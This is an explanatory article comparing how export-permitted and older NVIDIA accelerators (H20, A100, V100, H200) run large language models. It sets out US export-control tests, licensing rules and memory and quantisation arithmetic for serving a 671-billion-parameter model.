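# How well export-permitted and older AI chips run frontier models, and what chip controls leave available

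## The chips and the two phases of running a model

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI. The best-known accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips, and the American company NVIDIA designs most of them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which accelerators companies may sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these rules, has mostly set its limits on arithmetic speed. That speed matters most for training, the process that creates a model. Running a finished model, called inference, often depends more on the size of a chip's memory and on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read from that memory.

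NVIDIA's H20 shows the difference most clearly. The company designed it for China after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, keeping the memory and bandwidth of a leading chip but giving up most of the arithmetic speed. H20s are still in heavy use nearly three years later. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a service that runs a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters on them. China's data centres also hold older NVIDIA chips, such as the A100 and the V100.

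How well do these chips run frontier models, the most capable models of the day? And if the controls aim at training, how much inference capacity do they leave available?

### Training and inference

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers fixed by training. To process a token, the chip multiplies a numerical representation of it by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer predicts the next token. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the computation for each token at about two operations per parameter in use, a multiplication and an addition, plus a smaller amount that depends on the length of the text.

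Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, because the chip must also work out how each weight contributed to the error and adjust that weight. The usual rule is six operations per parameter per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply it to Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and get 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At peak 16-bit speed, ten thousand H100s, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022, would need about a week to do this, and ten thousand H20s would need seven weeks. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, but the gap shows why a regulator worried about training would measure chips by operations per second.

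The processor also has to fetch the model's weights from the memory next to it before it can use them. Fetching takes far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation. Those values describe an older manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed. How efficiently a chip runs a model therefore depends heavily on how much computation it does with each weight it fetches.

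### One short request

The small Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 16 GB. For example, a user might send it a prompt of 2,000 tokens, which is three or four pages of text, and the model might write an answer of 300 tokens.

In the first phase, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt. All 2,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together in each layer, fetching each weight once and applying it to all of them. On an H100, fetching the 16 GB of weights takes about 5 milliseconds and the roughly 32 trillion arithmetic operations take about 32 milliseconds, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

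The model then writes its answer in the second phase, decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to produce them one at a time. For each token, it reads all 16 GB of weights again and uses each weight once. The reading still takes about 5 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes less than a fiftieth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of the step. Bandwidth now limits how fast the chip runs, and a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same bandwidth would write the answer no faster.

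The same calculation for the H20 gives a prefill time of about 216 milliseconds, compared with 32 on the H100, because the H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's arithmetic throughput. Each decode step takes 4 milliseconds instead of 4.8, because the H20 has higher memory bandwidth. Over the whole request, the H20 needs about 1.42 seconds and the H100 about 1.47. These are ideal times that no real system reaches, and how close they are depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer. With a prompt of 20,000 tokens and an answer of 100, the H20 would take about three times as long as the H100.

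*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured both phases on an H100, using this Llama model and three others. During prefill, the main matrix multiplications of the dense models kept the chip's execution units at 92% of their peak rate on average. During decode, with one to eight requests at a time, the average was 9.4%. Even that overstates the useful work, because an H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows and each request in decode supplies only one row. A single request therefore uses one sixty-fourth of each block.

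### The KV cache, batching and experts

To predict the next token, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The serving software stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache, because recomputing them at every step would be very wasteful. Decode has to read both this cache and the weights at every step. For the short request above, the cache takes up about 0.3 GB, compared with 16 GB for the weights, but it grows with every token. Patel and Singh calculate that the same model's cache takes up 0.5 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, which is more than the weights.

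Operators use some of the idle arithmetic capacity by batching requests. A chip that processes 32 requests together (a batch size of 32) reads the weights once per step and produces 32 tokens, one for each user. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from H20s serving DeepSeek-R1 at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Each chip produced 278 tokens per second with 8 requests and 675 with 32. Total output (throughput) rose by a factor of 2.4, while the speed each user saw fell from about 35 tokens per second to 21.

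Throughput does not rise in proportion to batch size, for two reasons. Each request has its own KV cache, so batching does not reduce the memory reads for that cache. Larger batches also eventually saturate the arithmetic units, and a chip with few of them reaches that limit at a smaller batch size. An H20 therefore gains less from very large batches than an H100 does.

Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of a model's parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 128 experts per layer, of which 8 handle any given token (*LatentMoE*, 2026). As its name indicates, the model has 235 billion parameters in total, of which each token uses about 22 billion, called the active parameters. Each token therefore requires as much arithmetic as it would in a 22-billion-parameter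 model, but the memory still has to hold all 235 billion parameters because the next token may need any of them.

This is a favourable trade for a chip with a lot of memory and little arithmetic capacity. But it makes batching less effective, because different tokens use different experts and the chip must read every expert that at least one token in the batch needs. Liu estimates that when 64 tokens each use 8 of 256 experts, a step reads about 87% of the experts. Adding a request to a small batch therefore adds weights to read. A new request shares almost all of its reading with the others only once the batch uses nearly all the experts.

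### What the datasheets list

The table gives peak figures for the relevant chips, in the versions NVIDIA mounts on server boards. Arithmetic speed is in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s for floating-point numbers), and "dense" means without the shortcut described below the table.

| Chip | Year | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense 16-bit | Dense 8-bit | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) | Power (W) |
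|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 32 | 0.90 | 125 | none | 300 | 300 |
| A100 40 GB | 2020 | 40 | 1.56 | 312 | 624 | 600 | 400 |
| A100 80 GB | 2020 | 80 | 2.04 | 312 | 624 | 600 | 400 |
| A800 | 2022 | 80 | 2.04 | 312 | 624 | 400 | 500 (water-cooled) |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 | 1,979 | 900 | 700 |
| H800 | 2023 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 | 1,979 | 400 | 700 |
| H20 96 GB | 2024 | 96 | 4.0 | 148 | 296 | 900 | 400 |
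| H20 141 GB | in use by 2026 | 141 | 4.8 | 148 | 296 | 900 | – |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 989 | 1,979 | 900 | 700 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 180 | 7.7 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheet (2021), and the V100's bandwidth and links come from a comparison by ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory. The figures for the H800 and the smaller H20 come from Zhang and colleagues. LMSYS reports that the B300, a newer Blackwell chip with 8 TB/s, has 1.67 times the bandwidth of the larger H20, which puts the larger H20 at about 4.8 TB/s. The B200 figures come from Lenovo Press, the server maker's documentation arm. The 8-bit figures for the A100 and A800 apply only to whole numbers, while the later chips also handle 8-bit floating point.

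All of these are ceilings. On a working H20 cluster Liu measured 81% of the listed bandwidth and 89% of the listed 8-bit arithmetic.

Arithmetic figures from other sources may be dense or sparse, which matters when comparing chips. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's chips can skip half of the multiplications if two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This doubles the peak figure, but only for models pruned to fit the pattern, and vendors often print the doubled number. NVIDIA's own page for the H200 lists 3,958 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, with only a footnote mark to show that the figure is sparse. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists both the dense figure, 1,979, and the sparse one, 3,958.

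TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) credits the H200 with 13 times the computing performance of the H20 because it divides the H200's sparse figure, 3,958, by the H20's dense figure, 296. Comparing dense figures for both chips gives a ratio of 6.7. That is still a large gap, but arguments about what an H200 sale would add to China's capacity should use the lower ratio.

Link speeds are also easy to misread. NVIDIA's headline figure for NVLink, its connection between chips in a server, adds both directions together, so the H200's 900 GB/s means 450 GB/s each way. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* uses the one-way figure. Memory bandwidth also depends on the version of the chip. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card, which has only 2 TB/s according to NVIDIA's H100 datasheet.

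### Bandwidth-rich chips and old chips

The H20 and the V100 are both weak compared with a B200, but in different ways, though discussions of China's chip supply sometimes group them together. The H20 is not much faster than the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic (148 TFLOP/s against 125), despite being seven years newer. But it has more than four times the V100's memory bandwidth, and more bandwidth than an H100. A B200 has fifteen times the H20's arithmetic throughput but less than twice its bandwidth.

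This lopsidedness was deliberate. Shortly after NVIDIA's plans became known, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the new chips sat just inside the limits on performance and on performance per area of silicon. They also reported that one of the chips was over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. Mass production had not begun yet, and the figure is close to the H20's 19% lead in bandwidth, so it is safer to apply it to decode than to whole requests. Prefill can more than cancel the lead, as the long-prompt example showed.

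The V100 and the A100 were balanced designs, the best all-round chips of 2017 and 2020, but their arithmetic speed and bandwidth are both low by current standards. An 80 GB A100 would take about 2.5 seconds to handle the short request above and a V100 about 5.6, compared with 1.4 for the H20. Nearly all of the difference arises in decode. The older chips also provide less bandwidth per watt, with 3 GB/s for a V100 and about 5 for an 80 GB A100, compared with about 10 for a 96 GB H20.

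Nvidia made the A800 and the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls, which limited link speed as well as arithmetic. Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023) lists the slower link as the only difference between an A800 and an A100, so the A800 is now as dated as the A100. The H800 likewise kept the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of the H100. Its slower links matter when a model is too large for one chip and the chips must exchange results at every layer.

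An operator with H20s can choose work that suits them, such as long answers to short prompts, or use other chips for prefill. The V100 suits neither phase, so its operators have to run smaller models, accept slow answers, or use many more chips.

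## Finding which chips the export rules allow

The first test an exporter has to apply does not include memory bandwidth, even though bandwidth makes the H20 useful. Since October 2023, BIS has classified AI chips under entry 3A090 of its control list by total processing performance and performance density. Both numbers come from arithmetic speed, and anyone with a chip's datasheet and silicon area can calculate them.

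### The two measures

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation. The speed used is for dense calculations, not sparse ones. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on datasheets. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP.

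The choice of number format usually makes little difference. Halving the bit length tends to double the speed, and the two changes cancel out.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers have used in their leading processes for about a decade. BIS added this measure because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by replacing one large chip with several small, fast ones that each stay below the limit.

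The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) combined the measures to define two tiers, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the criteria in either of that tier's rows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (upper) | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a (upper) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lower) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (lower) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

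Selling chips from either tier to China requires a licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Lower-tier chips had an easier route, an exception under which a company notifies BIS before shipping and waits for its answer. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

### Classifying the chips

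The H20's TPP is 2,368 at both its 16-bit speed (148 × 16) and its 8-bit speed (296 × 8). That is just under 2,400, so the first row of the lower tier does not apply. But it is above 1,600, so the rest of the classification depends on density. NVIDIA builds the H20 on the same 814 mm² die as the H100 and disables many of the arithmetic units, but the disabled silicon still counts as area. The density is therefore 2,368 / 814 = 2.91, below the 3.2 that would put the chip in the lower tier.

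The same steps for the other chips, with NVIDIA's published die areas, give these results:

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | none |
| A100, A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | upper |
| H100, H800, H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | upper |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | none |

Some of these margins are small. The A100 exceeds 4,800 by 4%, so a version 4% slower would have fallen into the lower tier. The H20 is 1.3% below its limit.

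In practice, a single-die chip cannot reach a TPP of 2,400 and stay out of the lower tier. It would need a density below 1.6, which means more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, and lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 860 mm².

Smaller chips reach the density limit first. NVIDIA planned two of them alongside the H20 and fitted each of the three chips closely to a different part of the table. The L20, on a 609 mm² die, has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, just below 3.2. The L2 is denser, at about 5.2, but its TPP is 1,544, and density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600.

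Even for chips outside both tiers, BIS separately requires licences for sales to companies on its Entity List, sales to military users, and sales for supercomputers in China.

### How the tests changed from 2022 to 2025

BIS published the first version of the controls in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, to restrict China's access to advanced computing for weapons design, military modernisation and surveillance. The rule created entry 3A090 for chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

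At that time a chip needed a licence only if its speed times bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Connections to memory did not count towards the 600 GB/s. The A100 met both conditions, at 4,992 and 600 GB/s, so NVIDIA had to lower only one figure to keep selling without a licence. It gave the A800 and H800 slower links to other chips, which let the H800's speed times bit length stay at more than three times the limit.

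In October 2023, BIS replaced its test of link speed with one of performance density. The A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their computing performance alone. A chip with low computing performance could have links of any speed, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the full link speed of the H100. The rules didn't restrict memory either. The H20 was worse than the H800 for training, but its links and memory were better for inference.

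In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI accelerator. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a third paragraph to the entry, 3A090.c, which requires a licence for any stack whose bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package. Every stack then in production exceeded that limit. BIS aimed to keep HBM from Chinese companies that make their own accelerators. The new paragraph did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could buy an H20 with its memory but could not buy the same memory separately.

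BIS issued more rules in the last weeks of the Biden administration, described in *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) by Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm. One of them, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covered chips that Chinese firms design and foreign factories make. BIS told manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the upper tier unless they can show otherwise by an accepted method. These measures did not affect the H20.

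In April 2025, the US government restricted H20 sales without changing 3A090. It told NVIDIA directly that the company now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered in any of them. According to NVIDIA's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

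The worry about supercomputers has a basis in the October 2022 rules, which define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 PFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 PFLOP/s of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high). An H20 delivers about 44 TFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic, and a PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s, so roughly 4,500 H20s, or 570 servers, would reach the threshold. That is not an unusual size for an AI cluster. Selling chips for such a cluster could have needed a licence even when the chip itself did not.

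The April requirement was the first to cover a finished AI chip because of its memory bandwidth, but it came without a published threshold. A company designing a new chip for China knew that matching the H20 would be too much, but had no formula for working out how much less would be allowed.

In July 2025 NVIDIA said that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20, and in August the Commerce Department began issuing them, with the expectation that the government would receive 15% of the revenue. The H20 could therefore be exported without a licence until April 2025 and with one from that August, so whether a claim that it was "legal" to sell is accurate depends on the date.

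### The January 2026 rule and the H200

BIS had presumed it would refuse any licence to sell the H200 to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales, and BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For some chips, BIS now reviews each licence application case by case instead of presuming it will refuse. Exporters still need a licence, and BIS can refuse it.

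To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the TPP limit seems to have been set to include it. NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 7,700 GB/s. The A100 is well under both.

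This was the first published ceiling on a finished AI chip's memory bandwidth. The definition covers all the memory attached to a chip, whether inside its package or beside it on the board, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by moving memory out of the package. The only exception is memory that the chip reaches through its links to other chips, provided the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

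Most of the rule consists of conditions on the sale:

- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale there. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, NVIDIA could export up to 300,000.
- **Supply.** The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
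- **Testing.** Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications, including TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory may test a sample that it chooses itself.
- **Use.** The exporter must confirm that the buyer is not a military user, describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list the remote users it intends to serve in China and six other countries.

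The volume condition rules out chips made only for China. The H20 is far below both technical limits, but NVIDIA did not sell it in the United States, so a cap of half its US sales allows no exports under this policy. BIS also says the policy covers chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The H200 can therefore qualify under the rule, while the weaker H20 still depends on its separate licences.

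BIS reviews licence applications case by case only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If a company ships the same H200 from a third country, or sells it to the foreign branch of a Chinese firm, BIS still presumes denial. So a Chinese company has a better chance of obtaining H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

TSMC makes NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan, so the requirement to export from the United States means they have to enter the country for testing before they can go to China. Morgan Lewis notes, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), that the policy came with higher US tariffs on these chips. The tariff was 25%, the same as the share of revenue that Trump had said the government would take.

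### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent remote access to one. This was lawful for most of the period of the controls because BIS did not regard remote use as an export. BIS took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese firms could therefore use the newest American chips in Malaysia, for instance, as long as someone else owned them.

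BIS first clarified how the rules treat a buyer's ownership. Since November 2023, sellers of 3A090 chips had needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to its branch elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing chips worldwide, moved part of this requirement to another paragraph. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May.

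That left rented chips, which BIS covered with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS says it is concerned about computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule explicitly targets inference too. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

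The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An operator would pass it by using about 760 H200s (95 standard eight-chip servers), 2,400 A100s (300 servers) or 334 B200s (42 servers) to serve the companies concerned. The threshold is based on total arithmetic speed and excludes memory.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the chips that count towards the total are those in entries 3A090 and 4A090, except HBM sold separately, along with related items in other entries that contain such chips. On this reading, neither the H20 nor the V100 counts, because both fall outside the two tiers of 3A090. The April 2025 licence requirement does not change that, because the government imposed it on H20 sales without adding the chip to 3A090. If H20s did count, about 5,070 of them would reach the threshold.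 As it is, a foreign operator could rent out any number of H20s or V100s to a Chinese customer without triggering this control, though it might have trouble obtaining H20s.

Splitting a service across several sites does not avoid the threshold because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work among themselves as a unified whole. The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, however small the American share of the server's value. It applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will serve a covered customer above the threshold, so its effect depends heavily on how carefully sellers and operators check their customers.

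BIS also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to all shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document.

Parts of the November rule may change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues. The firm also says some of BIS's assertions about past rentals to Chinese companies are contestable. Congress could settle the question of BIS's authority over remote access by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and which would grant that power expressly. The November rule instead applies to the physical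 chip, requiring a licence for its shipment or a later change in its use.

### Chips already delivered

None of these rules requires a Chinese company to return or switch off a chip it bought lawfully. An A100 bought in 2021, an H800 bought in the summer of 2023 and an H20 bought in 2024 are all still lawful to run, although the seller would have needed a licence to deliver the same chip a few months later. Tighter rules therefore limit additions to China's stock of chips but leave the existing chips in use.

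US law treats a change of user or purpose within one country as a transfer. Transferring a controlled chip can need a licence, just as exporting it does. A Chinese cloud company that sells its old A100s to another Chinese firm would legally need a licence, but BIS has few means of checking what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

Smuggled chips have no such protection, because a general prohibition in the export regulations forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item they know was exported illegally. This explains why BIS qualified its guidance of May 2026. The guidance confirmed that sales to Chinese branches abroad had always needed licences, but added that, "until further notice", it did not require bona fide data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips.

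The November rule is stricter with chips outside China. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, the operator needs a licence even if the chips arrived years earlier for another purpose. Operators already providing such a service have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". For a Chinese company, rented capacity abroad is therefore less secure than chips it already has at home.

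The January rule also imposes obligations on companies that export H200s to China. If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers will not give military users remote access, and will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. No comparable obligations applied to the H800s and H20s that companies bought before those chips needed licences.

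### Bills in Congress

The executive branch sets these rules through regulations and letters, which it can change without a vote in Congress, as it did twice for the H20 within four months. Members of Congress have tried to write some of the limits into law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final text that December left it out. The supply condition in the January 2026 rule has a similar aim.

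The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, a week after BIS made H200 sales to China possible.

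## Checking whether a model fits in memory

After finding out which chips are available, an operator has to check that the model fits in their memory. None of these chips can hold a frontier model alone, so the operator spreads the model over several and treats their memory as one pool. The pool has to hold the weights, the KV cache of every request in progress, and some overhead, such as buffers for intermediate results and for messages between chips. The weights take up the same space no matter how many people use the model. The memory left after the weights and overhead holds the KV caches, so it determines how many requests can run at once.

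### The memory budget

Liu gives a formula for the largest number of simultaneous requests, N:

N = s × (M − W − O) / (L × k)

- M is the memory of one chip, W the weights stored on that chip, and O the overhead on that chip.
- L is the length of a request in tokens, counting both the prompt and the answer.
- k is the size of the KV cache per token.
- s is the number of ways the chips divide the cache. It is 1 if every chip needs a full copy, and equals the number of chips if each request's cache sits on only one of them.

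Liu's example is a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each, on 16 H20s with 96 GB each. The cache takes 70 KB per token, so a request of 8,192 tokens needs about 0.57 GB.

The most common layout is tensor parallelism, which splits every weight matrix across the chips. Each H20 then holds about 42 GB of weights. Liu's results imply an overhead of about 14 GB, which leaves 40 GB for the cache. DeepSeek's attention layers keep one compressed record per token, and all the parallel parts of a layer (its "heads") use that record. Every chip therefore needs a full copy of the cache, even though the heads are split across chips. So s is 1, and the limit is 70 requests.

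The operator can instead assign each request's attention to a single chip and divide only the experts. Every chip then needs its own copy of the non-expert weights, so the weights grow to 59 GB per chip and the space for the cache shrinks to 23 GB. But s is now 16, and the limit rises to 644 requests on the same hardware.

Both limits fall in proportion as requests get longer. With requests of 128,000 tokens each, the first layout has room for 4 and the second for about 41. V3.2's sparse attention reads only selected parts of the cache at each step, but this does not raise the limits, because the chip still has to store the whole cache in case a later token needs any part of it.

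### Counting chips for a 671-billion-parameter model

The memory that a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For 671 billion parameters, that is 1,342 GB at 16 bits, 671 GB at 8 bits and about 336 GB at 4 bits. Dividing by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips, but operators usually use whole nodes of eight chips.

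The table gives both counts. The figures in the fourth column allow 15% of the memory for overhead, the share Liu's figures imply, and at least 2 GB per chip for the cache. The last column lists the configurations recommended for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model of the same size, in the documentation for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

| Chip and format | Chips, weights only | Nodes, weights only | Nodes with overhead and cache | Nodes recommended |
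|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 96 GB, 16-bit | 14 | 2 | 3 | not listed |
| H20 96 GB, 8-bit | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| H20 96 GB, 4-bit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A100 80 GB, 16-bit | 17 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A100 80 GB, 8-bit | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A100 80 GB, 4-bit | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V100 32 GB, 16-bit | 42 | 6 | 7 | not listed |
| V100 32 GB, 8-bit | 21 | 3 | 4 | not listed |
| V100 32 GB, 4-bit | 11 | 2 | 2 | not listed |

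At 8 bits, whether the model can run on one node of H20s depends on overhead. Seven H20s hold 672 GB, 1 GB more than the weights need, and a full node of eight has 97 GB to spare. That is about 12 GB per chip, less than the overhead in Liu's example, so the node could load the weights but might not have room for a single request. A node of 141 GB H20s holds 1,128 GB and avoids the problem. SGLang recommends a single node for the H200, which also has 141 GB.

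For the A100 at 16 bits, the recommended setup has one more node than the arithmetic requires, probably because tensor parallelism works best when the chips can divide a layer evenly. The model's 128 attention heads divide evenly among 32 chips but not among 24.

The A100 is also missing from SGLang's main 8-bit row because it cannot compute with the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek released the model. SGLang lists it separately, under an 8-bit integer format.

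### Which formats each chip can compute with

A floating-point (FP) format stores each number as a few significant digits and an exponent, while an integer (INT) format stores evenly spaced whole numbers. Each generation of NVIDIA chips has matrix units built for particular formats.

| Generation | Chips | Formats of 16 bits or fewer in the matrix units |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | FP16 |
| Ampere | A100, A800 | FP16, BF16, INT8, INT4 |
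| Hopper | H100, H800, H200, H20 | FP16, BF16, FP8, INT8 |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | FP16, BF16, FP8, INT8, FP4 |

BF16 uses as much memory as FP16 but covers a far wider range of values, with fewer significant digits. FP16 cannot represent values above 65,504. Most developers now train in BF16, which the V100 doesn't support in hardware, so a V100 operator has to either convert the weights to FP16 and check that no intermediate result overflows, or compute in 32 bits at about an eighth of the speed.

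A chip can store weights in a format that it cannot compute with. The software keeps the weights compressed in memory, expands each one inside the processor to a format the matrix units accept, and then multiplies. An A100 with 4-bit weights reads about a quarter of the bytes it would read at 16 bits, but it does the same number of multiplications, still at 16-bit speed. This compression therefore saves memory and bandwidth but not arithmetic, so it helps decode and does little for prefill.

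H20 operators can do slightly better by expanding 4-bit weights to 8 bits instead of 16, because the H20's Hopper architecture has FP8 units. The Ant Group service that LMSYS describes does this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, storing the experts in 4 bits and converting the activations (the intermediate results that the weights multiply) to FP8 as it runs.

### What rounding costs in accuracy

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest one that the smaller format can represent. The usual 4-bit floating-point format has only 15 distinct values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, a scale of 0.02 maps it to 6. A weight of 0.033 in the same block becomes 1.65 and rounds to 1.5, which the scale converts back to 0.030. A few unusually large weights can cause the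 small ones in their block to round to zero. If this block also contained a weight of 1.2, the scale would have to be 0.2, and the 0.033 would round to zero.

The scales take up some memory too. MXFP4, an industry standard, stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 values, so each value takes 4.25 bits in total. NVIDIA's NVFP4 stores one for every 16, which makes it 4.5 bits. The 671-billion-parameter model therefore takes up 356 GB in MXFP4 or 377 GB in NVFP4, instead of 336 GB, which doesn't change the node counts above.

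Measured accuracy losses from 4-bit formats are small on very large models. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* (2026) compares two 4-bit versions of a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. The official release, which keeps activations at 16 bits, scored 89.62% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A version with both weights and activations in MXFP4 scored 89.05%, even though its maker used plain rounding with no correction. LMSYS reports that the H20 service solved 95.5% of 1,000 school mathematics problems, just above its acceptance threshold of 95%. On 200 of these problems, the same 4-bit method scored 97% with a smaller DeepSeek model, while other 4-bit methods scored 96.5% to 97.5%.

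None of these comparisons includes a 16-bit version of the same model, so they measure the differences between compressed versions rather than the full loss from compression. A sample of 200 problems is also too small to reveal a loss of one or two points. The tests are fairly easy and their answers are short, so errors have little chance to build up.

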